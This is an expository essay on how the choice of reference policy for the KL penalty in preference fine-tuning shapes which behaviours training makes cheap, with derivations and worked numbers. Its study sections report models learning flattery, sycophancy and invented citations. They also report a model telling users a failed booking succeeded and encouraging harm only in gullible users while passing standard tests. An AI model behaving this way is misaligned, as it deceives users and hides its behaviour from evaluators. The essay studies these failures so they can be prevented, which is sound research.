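# Choosing the reference policy for the KL penalty in preference fine-tuning

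## Preference fine-tuning, the KL penalty and the reference policy

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training in which a language model learns from people's judgements of its responses. Learning to predict text teaches a model to continue a document plausibly, but not necessarily to answer a question well. Because nobody has a formula for a good answer, developers show people several answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more of the kind people pick. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

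In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is a language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Most versions of RLHF keep the policy close to another model, the reference policy, by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the two diverge. The penalty stays small for anything the reference does fairly often, good or bad, so the choice of reference determines which behaviors the policy can learn with little penalty.

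### From text prediction to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the pipeline its standard form with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The pipeline begins with a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of internet text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The KL penalty uses the probability that a model gives to every possible response, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the ones before it.

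Supervised fine-tuning comes next. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting SFT model already behaves like an assistant, but imitation doesn't teach it which of two passable answers people would prefer.

Comparisons supply that. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number r. For each pair, training lowers the loss

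−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap in r between two responses is then the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. A gap of 1 means that labelers should pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

The reward model only roughly predicts what a particular group of people would choose. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy.

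No human takes part in the last step. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Still, the score is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality the developers want.

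### KL divergence, in nats

To penalise drift one needs a measure of it, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(outcome) × log( P(outcome) / Q(outcome) ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that a user asks for an opinion of a business plan, and that responses come in two sorts, frank and flattering. The reference flatters 1% of the time. After training, the policy flatters 50% of the time. Then

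KL(policy || reference) = 0.5 × log(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.50/0.99) = 1.96 − 0.34 ≈ 1.61 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters. With the same numbers, KL(reference || policy) is only 0.64 nats. The gap widens at the extremes. If the policy produces only flattering responses, KL(policy || reference) is 4.61 nats, while KL(reference || policy) is infinite because the reference still produces frank responses and the policy never does. If the policy never produces flattering responses, KL(policy || reference) is 0.01 nats, and KL(reference || policy) is again infinite.

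RLHF uses KL(policy || reference), called the reverse KL, which is an average over text the policy generates. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty is large where the new model puts substantial probability on text that was improbable under the reference. The penalty is small when the policy stops doing something the reference did, so it prevents new behavior much more effectively than it preserves old behavior. For example, a policy that discards half of the reference's probability and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats.

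This direction is also practical because a developer can estimate the KL divergence without enumerating all possible responses. The developer samples some responses from the policy, adds up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens under each model, and takes the difference.

### The penalised objective

Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy || reference).

The coefficient β is a price, the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs. The same rule holds for single responses, each of which earns

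r − β × log( policy probability / reference probability ).

If a response with a reward of 3 has become 3,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference, the logarithm of that ratio is about 8. With β at 0.1, the penalty is therefore about 0.8, which leaves a reward of 2.2. A known formula gives the best policy under this objective by raising or lowering each response's reference probability according to its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) lists "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control" among the method's earlier names.

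Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the penalty to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), three years before InstructGPT. On two writing tasks with passages of about 24 tokens, they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful continuations. On summarisation they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy's output varied, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and in the writing tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labelers were not instructed to judge. Ouyang and colleagues gave one reason, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

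These are reasons to distrust the reward model, not the labelers. A policy that strays far from the reference may produce gibberish that the reward model scores highly and any labeler would reject. But a reward model can also correctly predict a labeler's mistaken judgment of a response. Researchers designed the penalty for the first failure, and whether it helps with the second depends on how the reference policy already behaves.

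The penalty is still common, though less universal than it was. According to Lambert's textbook, most RLHF implementations include it as of 2026, most frequently with the instruction-tuned model as the reference; an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning is an alternative. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also uses a β and a fixed reference, often the SFT model. Many developers have dropped the penalty for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or coding. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert cites the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, along with his own team's terminal agent. His team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and settled on β = 0. He argues that checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. The choice of reference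 therefore matters most when training for human approval, which a program cannot check in this way.

### Winning approval without being better

Raters spend a few minutes at most on a response and judge it by what they can notice in that time. Anything that improves their impression without improving the response will therefore earn reward. The plainest example is flattery. When someone submits a weak short story, raters prefer a response that calls it moving to one that points out the flat dialogue. Confident wrong arguments work on raters who cannot check each step, so a fluent proof with a false move in the middle may well win against a correct answer that admits some doubt. Fabricated evidence works because it looks like a check already done. Raters can read an invented study, complete with a journal name and a percentage, in seconds, but would need perhaps ten minutes to find out that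 it doesn't exist.

PPO can make a model more flattering without the model intending it. If flattering responses occasionally appear among the policy's samples and score slightly higher, PPO makes them more frequent, and keeps doing so as long as the gain in score exceeds the KL penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues ran into a mild case of this. Their summarisation model copied whole sentences from the source, yet labelers preferred its output to the human-written summaries on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They even preferred a trivial baseline that copied the first three sentences. The researchers suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, since it is very easy to check. This shortcut was reasonable, because the copied summaries were mostly accurate (26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news, by the researchers' own reading). But the researchers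 admitted that the labelers were rewarding something other than the quality the project was after. Later human studies have looked at answers that actually mislead.

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, three days after completing its release, because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the early diagnosis that several changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of those changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users in a small trial before the launch had seemed to like the model. The episode is good evidence that user approval and quality can diverge in a real product, but it doesn't show which reference policy would have prevented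 the problem, because OpenAI disclosed neither its reference policy nor its β.

### A limit on how far the attack may move

Work on image classifiers offers a useful comparison. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no change but a classifier mislabels it. The size of the alteration has to be limited, because otherwise an attacker could just replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore fixes a set of allowed changes around each image and defines the attack as finding the change within that set that makes the classifier's error largest. A typical limit lets each pixel move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

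Such a limit lets researchers say what a defence is supposed to withstand and compare one defence with another. It does not protect a model by itself. Mądry and colleagues' hardened classifier for small colour photographs kept only 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacking language models no longer has a useful limit of this kind. Harmful output is harmful however strange the prompt that produced it, so requiring attackers to stay close to an original prompt is no longer a meaningful restriction.

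In preference fine-tuning, the rater (or the reward model that imitates the rater) takes the place of the classifier, the response is the input, and the optimiser searches for responses that raise the rating. The KL penalty is the closest equivalent to a limit on how far the input may move.

The KL penalty is only loosely analogous to the pixel rule. The pixel rule sets a hard limit, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh the KL penalty. The pixel rule also applies to each image separately, while KL is averaged over prompts, so a policy with an average divergence of 1 nat per prompt may diverge by 20 nats on one prompt in twenty and not at all on the others.

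The choice of distance measure matters most here, though. Mądry and colleagues chose their set to capture how similar two images look to a person, and they acknowledged that the pixel rule does this imperfectly. KL divergence limits how improbable the policy's responses can be under the reference, but it doesn't account for their effect on the rater. Suppose that one in twenty of the reference's responses contains an invented citation and one in a million is in rhymed couplets. A policy that always invents a citation may deceive most of its raters with a KL divergence of only about 3 nats, while one that always rhymes deceives nobody but has a divergence of nearly 14 nats.

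### Four candidate references

Since the yardstick is improbability under the reference, everything turns on which model supplies the probabilities. There are four main candidates.

- The pretrained model has learned only to predict text, so its habits are those of the people who wrote that text, including the ones who flatter, bluff and invent.
- The SFT model has gone on to imitate example responses, and its habits lean towards whatever those examples contain.
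- A periodically updated reference is a copy of the policy itself, which the developer replaces from time to time during training (a reference reset), so that the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the policy instead of from the starting point.
- A curated reference is one that developers build or alter on purpose, so that chosen behaviours, such as known forms of manipulation, are very unlikely or impossible under it.

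In the business-plan example, a policy that flatters half the time diverges by 1.61 nats from a reference that flatters 1% of the time, but by only 0.22 nats from one that flatters 20% of the time. With β at 0.5, the penalty falls from 0.81 points of reward to 0.11, though the policy and its effect on users are the same. For each candidate reference, we should therefore ask which ways of misleading a rater would incur only a small penalty.

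## How the reference sets the cost of a behaviour

Two short calculations make that question quantitative. The first gives the policy that training would reach if it maximised the penalised objective perfectly. The second gives the divergence that a single behaviour, such as flattering the user, requires. Both assume an ideal optimiser, and a later section covers how real training differs.

### The best policy under the penalty

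Take one prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference, and r(y) for the reward. The objective for this prompt is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

and the probabilities π(y) have to sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. It handles the constraint by adding a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a constant to be chosen at the end. At the maximum, a small change in the probability of any one response makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to π(y) is zero:

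r(y) − β( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Only the reward and the logarithm vary from response to response. Dividing by β and collecting the rest into one constant gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant.

Exponentiating both sides, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the optimal policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

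The ideal policy is the reference with each response's probability reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by e, or about 2.7.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof without calculus. Solving the formula above for r(y) and substituting it back turns the objective into

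β log Z − β × KL(π || π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when the policy equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum. Any other policy's objective value is lower by β times its divergence from π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the result as a Bayesian update in which the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. A behaviour that is common under the reference has a high prior probability, so it takes a lot of contrary reward to remove, while a rare behaviour needs a lot of favourable reward to become common.

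The formula is old and undisputed. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived versions of it in 2005 and 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Direct preference optimisation also builds on it, so the reference has the same role there, at least in the ideal case.

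If the reference gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the response stays at zero however high it scores. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes the same point about a training method that aims at a reweighted copy of a frozen reference: the method can preserve or reweight only what the reference already contains. Ordinary language models, however, give every possible response some probability, so what matters in practice is how small that probability is.

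### The cost of one behaviour

Now sort the responses to the prompt into two groups, those that flatter and those that don't. The reference flatters with probability p and the trained policy with probability q. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the divergence then splits exactly into a part for the groups and a part for what happens inside them:

KL(policy || reference) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log( (1−q)/(1−p) ) + q × KL(flattering) + (1−q) × KL(other).

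Here KL(flattering) compares how the policy and the reference distribute probability among the flattering responses alone, and KL(other) does the same for the rest. The probability of a particular flattering response is the probability that the model flatters multiplied by the probability of that response given that it flatters. The log ratio of policy to reference therefore splits into log(q/p) and a remainder, and averaging over the policy's responses gives the formula.

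The last two terms are never negative, and they vanish if the policy keeps the reference's proportions within each group. The least divergence that takes a behaviour from p to q is therefore

C(p, q) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log( (1−q)/(1−p) ).

This calculation gave 1.61 nats for the business plan. When q = 1, the second term is zero and the KL divergence is log(1/p). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same decomposition to separate right from wrong answers in tasks that a program can check.

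The p in this formula is the reference's total probability of producing any response that shows the behaviour. A specific 200-word flattering response has a tiny probability, but there are so many ways to flatter that together they may make up 1% of the reference's output. Making a behaviour more common can therefore require little KL divergence even when each wording is improbable. The divergence rises above the minimum when only a few wordings earn the reward. If the reward model favours one stock phrase, for example, the policy has to concentrate on responses containing that phrase, which increases the divergence within the flattering group.

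The cost is also far from proportional to the increase in probability. Starting from p = 0.001, reaching 50% costs 2.76 nats, reaching 90% costs 5.89, and certainty costs 6.91. To see why, differentiate C with respect to q:

dC/dq = log( q/(1−q) ) − log( p/(1−p) ).

As the policy flatters more often, the KL penalty rises at a rate equal to the policy's log odds of flattering minus the reference's. The two are equal at the start of training, so the first small increase adds almost no penalty. The penalty therefore limits how much a behaviour that raters reward can increase, but never fully prevents the increase, however slight the gain in approval.

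### How far an approval gain carries a behaviour

Suppose that every flattering response earns Δ more reward than an honest response to the same prompt. The policy stops becoming more flattering when the gain from a little more flattery, Δ, equals its marginal cost, β × dC/dq. Rearranged, this is

log odds after training = log odds under the reference + Δ/β.

Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(Δ/β). This also follows directly from the optimal policy formula, which gives each flattering response an extra factor of exp(Δ/β). According to *Rate or Fate?*, a penalty on the group-level divergence moves the log odds back towards the reference's value at a speed proportional to β and to their distance from that value.

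Flattery becomes the majority response when its odds pass 1, which happens once

Δ/β > log( (1−p)/p ).

In this example with invented numbers, flattery raises approval by Δ = 1, and three reference policies flatter with probabilities of one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in a million. The last three columns show the share of flattering responses after ideal training.

| Reference probability p | Cost of certainty | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
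|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 13% | 95.7% | over 99.99% |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 nats | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

With Δ = 1, flattery becomes the majority response once β falls below about 0.22 for the first reference, 0.14 for the second and 0.07 for the third. The choice of reference therefore makes a large difference at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, the first two references give nearly the same bad result, although the first flatters ten times as often as the second, and only the third still keeps flattery in the minority. At β = 0.05, flattery is the majority response with all three.

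The penalty depends on the logarithm of p, so even a large improvement in the reference raises it only slightly. Making flattery ten times rarer in the reference adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence of a policy that always flatters. At β = 0.1, that offsets an approval gain of 0.23. To offset a gain of 1, the reference would have to make flattery about 22,000 times rarer. A gain of 1 is not extreme, since on the usual scale for reward models, raters would still pick the honest response about 27% of the time.

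Raising β to reduce flattery can also reduce good behaviour. Suppose that checking a calculation before answering has the same reward gain as flattery, 1, and the same reference probability, 0.001. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 then reduces the probability of both from 95.7% to 13%. At a given β, the trained probability depends only on the reference probability and the reward, so checking will be more common than flattery only if the reference makes it more likely or the raters like it more.

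A value of β is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, because only the ratio Δ/β appears in the formula. Two developers who both report β = 0.1 may be applying very different penalties relative to the rewards if their reward models use different scales.

### When the gain varies

A single Δ is a simplification, because some flattering responses earn more reward than others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the general case for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Their result replaces exp(Δ/β) with the average of exp(r/β) among sycophantic responses divided by the same average among the others. Sycophancy grows if this ratio is greater than 1.

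Exponential weighting strongly favours the best-scoring responses, so a behaviour can grow even though raters dislike it on average. Suppose, in another invented case, that honest responses all score 0.5. Flattering responses usually score 0, but one in a hundred is skilful enough to score 2, so flattery averages only 0.02. The reference flatters 10% of the time. With β = 1, training reduces flattery to 6.7%. With β = 0.2, training raises it to 67%, and nearly all of what remains is the skilful kind. Shapira and colleagues warn that the direction of the change can depend on the strength of the penalty. A developer who checks only whether raters prefer honesty on average could miss an increase in flattery.

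They also observe that the change in probability is proportional to p(1−p), and conclude that a model already confident in its own knowledge will hardly become more sycophantic. This conclusion holds under a strong penalty, where the probability moves by roughly p(1−p)Δ/β. It fails under a weak penalty, because the other factor in their formula can be very large. In the middle row of the table, p(1−p) is only about 0.001, yet flattery still reaches 95.7% at β = 0.1.

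### Answers that raters cannot tell apart

So far, misleading responses have scored higher than honest ones. Often they will simply score the same, because the rater has no way to notice the difference. To see what happens then, divide the optimal probability of one response by that of another. Z cancels, leaving

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ] × exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β ).

If the two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is exp(0) = 1 for any β, so their odds are the same as under the reference. Likewise, if every misleading response scores the same as every good honest one, the ratio of the two groups' total probabilities doesn't change.

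Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe ideal training with a pass-or-fail reward as a filter, because it moves probability from failing responses to passing ones without changing the mixture among those that pass. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the same property as a cause of lost variety. They point out that among equally good answers, the one most likely under the reference stays most likely, and lowering β does not make the others more likely relative to it.

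Users may see more misleading answers even if the ratio of good, honest answers to misleading ones stays the same. Suppose a reference model answers history questions vaguely 60% of the time, gives good, honest answers 36% of the time, and gives otherwise good answers with an invented citation 4% of the time. Raters dislike vagueness and cannot spot the invented citations. As training drives vague answers towards zero, the honest answers approach 90% and those with invented citations approach 10%. The ratio between them is still nine to one, but users now see an invented citation two and a half times as often.

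Changing β cannot improve the nine-to-one ratio, but changing the reference can, in direct proportion. If only one in a hundred good answers under the reference had an invented citation, the final figure would be 1%. An improvement in the reference carries over in full when raters are indifferent to the behaviour, but even a large improvement may accomplish little when raters strongly reward a misleading behaviour.

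In principle, a developer could also correct the odds through the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues do this to recover variety. They add reward to good answers that are unlikely under the reference. Two responses end up equally likely when the difference in their rewards is β times the logarithm of their reference odds. By the same arithmetic, making the invented citations a hundred times less likely relative to honest answers would require deducting β log 100 from their reward, or 0.46 at β = 0.1. That deduction is small, but the raters in this example don't know which answers should receive it.

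Exact ties occur with pass-or-fail rewards, but a reward model outputs a continuous score, so two responses rarely tie. The change in their odds then depends on the size of the gap relative to β. A gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 1.6 at β = 0.1 and by 148 at β = 0.01. Even when two groups of responses have equal average scores, the odds between them can move away from the reference's. Shapira and colleagues explain that if misleading answers vary more in their scores, the highest-scoring ones raise the probability of the whole group.

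The result also applies to each prompt separately. If training raises the share of accepted answers more on some prompts than on others, that alone can change the overall misleading share of accepted answers. Li and colleagues calculated that this effect raised the overall share by 0.057 in a small multiplication task, although the share did not change on any individual prompt. To find out whether training has altered the mixture, a developer should therefore compare the odds prompt by prompt.

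### A penalty and a cap treat rare situations differently

The derivation of the optimum considered a single prompt. It applies to every prompt because, with a fixed β, the full objective is an average of these separate problems. If flattery earns a gain of 1 on only one prompt in a thousand, its odds on that prompt rise by a factor of exp(1/β), just as they would if it earned the same gain on every prompt.

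The average of p across prompts can therefore be misleading. Two references could both flatter in 1% of responses overall, one at the same rate on every prompt and the other at 2% on half the prompts and one in a million on the rest. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, fine-tuning with the first reference gives a policy that flatters 99.6% of the time on every prompt. Fine-tuning with the second gives one that flatters 99.8% of the time on the first half of the prompts and 2.2% on the rest.

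Some developers limit the average divergence instead. They may adjust β during training to reach a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did on their writing tasks, or stop training when the divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, the penalty increases proxy reward but not true reward. But that comparison uses overall scores, which would barely reflect a behaviour that appears in a few conversations.

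Under a cap, a behaviour that appears on a fraction f of prompts uses only f × C(p, q) of the allowance. Suppose a policy always manipulates 2% of users, in a way that had a one-in-a-million probability under the reference. The divergence is 13.8 nats on those users' prompts but only 0.28 nats averaged over all prompts, which is less than 5% of a 6-nat allowance. Even if the reference probability were one in a billion billion, the average would rise only to 0.83 nats, so a developer who watches the average would see nothing unusual.

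A cap on the average divergence also implies a value of β, but the developer doesn't set it directly. The best policy has the same exponential form as before, with β set so that the average divergence equals the cap. The same β applies to every prompt. If the cap is high and ordinary improvements use little of it, β is low, and rare manipulation is penalised lightly, as is every other departure from the reference. A low cap implies a higher β, but how much higher depends largely on the 98% of prompts without manipulation.

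### Manipulating the few users who reward it

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes an experiment close to this example. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the current model answered messages from simulated users, and another language model, acting as the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on those labels, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

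The experiment used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of comparisons, with its own β set to 0.1. KTO's loss differs from the penalised objective above, so we can't insert that 0.1 into exp(Δ/β) to predict the results. How strongly any such β constrains the policy also depends on whether the reference stays fixed or moves between rounds, since repeated resets change the total cost. The experiment didn't compare references, but it shows what an optimiser does with a reward that only a few users offer.

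Williams and colleagues first made every user exploitable. In conversations styled as therapy, the model learned to encourage gambling, drug use or theft when the user wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded. It left out the harms of risky choices users were considering and agreed with their political opinions, however extreme. Before training, the model almost always behaved well in most of these settings, although it already agreed readily with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though training could discover it only through random sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at picking up subtle changes in harmless replies that raise the rating.

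They then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. Each user had a short background note, which described the exploitable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller percentages. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the resulting model scored no differently from the starting model. This agrees with the calculation for separate prompts, in which a behaviour can become common where it is rewarded while the average over all prompts hardly changes.

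The users' reactions were artificial, and so were some of the situations; the booking tool, for example, always failed. The models were also small by current standards; the largest had 27 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce this kind of targeting, but not of how often it happens in commercial products.

The model can target users only if it can tell them apart. In the formulas, the "prompt" is everything the policy can see, including notes about the user and earlier messages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that manipulation gains 1 point with 2% of users and loses 1 point with the rest. If the prompt identifies the 2%, then at β = 0.1 the odds of manipulating them rise by a factor of 22,000. If nothing identifies them, manipulation loses 0.96 points on average, and its odds fall by a factor of nearly 15,000.

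The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were exploitable, Williams and colleagues replaced the note about gullibility with a favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The model learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and learned faster than with the original notes. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to tell the users apart during the conversation, 75% of its conversations with exploitable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

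The researchers note that paid raters are somewhat safer in this respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. Only tricks that work on raters in general can then earn reward. Users' thumbs-up clicks come from conversations full of personal detail. A reference that makes manipulation rare on average therefore offers little assurance, because the penalty depends on how likely the reference makes manipulation on the prompts of the users who would reward it.

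## Anchoring to the pretrained model

The oldest choice of reference is the pretrained model. Lambert traces KL control to Jaques and colleagues (2017), who took a model trained to predict sequences, fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning, and used a KL term to keep it close to the original model. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, which had been trained only to predict text.

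Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β with a feedback controller to reach their divergence targets. The controller subtracts the target from the current divergence, divides the difference by the target, limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of that value. If the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9, the result is 0.5, which is limited to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 updates. According to Lambert, the controller made experiments comparable because runs with different random seeds ended at the same divergence.

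Most developers now use an SFT model as the reference, but some have gone back to starting from the pretrained model. Lambert shows a run in which reinforcement learning began from the pretrained version of OLMo-2-7B, with no supervised stage. Over about a million episodes, the reward for checkable answers increased, while the KL divergence from the pretrained model rose and then fluctuated. This run had β = 0, so the developers measured the divergence without penalising it.

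Even without a KL penalty, the starting point can influence the result. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy happens to sample, and Lambert notes that this alone tends to keep the policy near its start. Some researchers argue that such training mostly "sharpens" the model, making likely responses more likely. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tests this by comparing training on correct answers with training that rewards text to which the original model assigned high probability. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a small Llama model reached 51.5% when rewarded for correct answers and 45.5% with sharpening, even when sharpening was stopped early to avoid a collapse. Rewarding correct answers therefore does more than sharpen the model, at least in mathematics. But the models had already had instruction training, so the experiment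 provides little evidence about how far a pretrained start constrains the outcome.

The argument for using a pretrained model as the reference is that it predicts what people write, so a policy that stays close to it should behave roughly as people do. The policy also won't inherit the tastes of the few dozen contractors who wrote an SFT model's examples. How reassuring this is depends on what people write and how well the model predicts it.

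### What web text makes cheap

People write flattery, sales copy, propaganda, fake reviews and phishing emails, and a model that predicts web text well has to predict these too. Familiar kinds of manipulation will therefore have appreciable probability under a pretrained reference. If 5% of the reference's responses are flattering, a policy that always flatters can have a KL divergence of only about 3 nats from the reference.

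The KL penalty is far larger for text that nobody would write. Suppose a meaningless string of 20 tokens gets a very high score from the reward model. If the reference gives each token a probability of 1 in 50,000, a policy that always produces the string has a KL divergence of about 216 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 21.6 points of reward, compared with 0.3 points for flattery. A pretrained reference is therefore well suited to keeping a policy from drifting into gibberish, which worried Ziegler and colleagues, but poorly suited to preventing flattery and other salesman-like behavior.

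Useful behaviour can also incur a large KL penalty. A pretrained model may continue the document without answering the question, for example by adding more questions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) had to filter out such responses, which were especially common in pretrained models. Training has to overcome the KL penalty on answering at all, and this may force the developer to choose a lower β than the risk of manipulation would justify.

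A reference that rarely answers the question worsens the usual trade-off in choosing β. In an invented example, the reference answers only 1% of the time, and 5% of those answers are flattering. The reward is 0 for a response that isn't an answer, 2 for an honest answer and 3 for a flattering one. At β = 0.5, the ideally trained policy still fails to answer 58% of the time. Lowering β to 0.2 nearly eliminates these failures, but 89% of responses are then flattering. If the reference always answered, with the same 5% of answers flattering, the developer could keep β at 0.5, and only 28% of responses would be flattering.

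### How the prompt changes the reference

A pretrained model has no fixed character and continues whatever document it seems to be in, so the same question can have very different continuations on a sales page and in a referee's report. If praise makes up 30% of continuations on the sales page and 2% in the report, the KL divergence of a policy that always praises is 1.2 nats on the sales page and 3.9 in the report, even though the pretrained model's weights are the same.

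Format matters for the same reason. Developers usually train assistants on text in a chat template, which marks user and assistant turns with special tokens that a pretrained model may hardly have seen. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) mostly used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, which pretrained models can read. When the chat template was used on early versions of one model, those versions failed a check with questions whose answers were known. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) ran every model with and without the template and found that the template neither created nor removed the sycophancy under study, though it changed some details, such as how firmly certain models held their answers.

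Developers need the pretrained model's probabilities under the exact format used in training, including any system prompt, because a model that rarely flatters in a plain question-and-answer format may still flatter more often in the chat template.

### How sycophantic are pretrained models?

Researchers have measured sycophancy, a kind of manipulative behaviour in which a model agrees with a user's stated opinions, in pretrained models many times, with conflicting results. Yao and colleagues recount the early history. Perez and colleagues (2022) reported that large pretrained models were already sycophantic, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency. In 2023, a rerun of one of their tests on OpenAI's models found little or no sycophancy in the pretrained models, and clear sycophancy only in later, instruction-tuned ones. In the same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy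 in the larger pretrained versions of Google's PaLM, and more after instruction tuning.

One plausible reason a model that only predicts text would agree with someone is that people who talk to each other online often share opinions, so agreement is a reasonable guess about how a conversation continues. If so, agreement should vary with the training text and the prompt, and recent measurements of it do vary a great deal.

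*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that pretrained models are not sycophantic. It tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact or a fake earlier reply from the assistant, and counted how often they switched from the right answer to the one the cue pointed to. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times, while the instruction-tuned version switched about 5,950 times. In three other model families, the pretrained model switched 1% to 4% as often as its tuned version.

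The fifth family was the exception, as the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B switched 5,580 times, more than its tuned version. Qwen's developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the result, but they couldn't test it.

These are counts of switches, not rates. They may exaggerate the difference, because a pretrained model that got fewer questions right without the cue had fewer right answers to lose. Yao and colleagues studied four of the same families and found nearly the reverse when a claim appeared alongside the question, with released models generally changing their answers less often than their pretrained versions.

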